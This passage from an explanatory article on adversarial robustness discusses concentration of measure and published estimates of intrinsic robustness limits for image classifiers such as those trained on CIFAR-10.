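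They also prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy sets that are far enough apart. In one example on a sphere, the first class's distances from a fixed point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded, so the bound from Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative. With a flat boundary between the classes, perturbations of up to 0.01 put only about 10% of the first class at risk and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. The two theorems are compatible because they cover different distributions.

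### Measuring the limit for real images

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limit for MNIST and CIFAR-10 from the images themselves. In most settings, the best networks at the time had much more adversarial error than concentration of measure requires.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found an even larger gap. They searched for a flat boundary with about 5% of CIFAR-10 images on one side and as few other images as possible close to it. On separate test images, the best boundary had 5.2% of the images on that side and 6.3% either on that side or within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of it, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method. On artificial Gaussian data, where the exact answer is 84.13%, the new method gave 84.18%.

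Concentration of measure therefore allows a classifier with about 5% ordinary error to have an adversarial risk of only 6.3%. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained still failed on 26% of images at that budget. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these data sets. However, their hypothetical classifier is right everywhere except on one side of the boundary, so it shows that the distribution permits low risk, but not that anyone could train such a network.

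Real classifiers also tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images, which need not all lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considered only error sets whose images have labels about as uncertain as those of the images that leading classifiers get wrong. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested. Xiong and colleagues point out that the new estimates are closer to the accuracies of real networks, so better training may have less room to improve those networks than the earlier estimates suggested.
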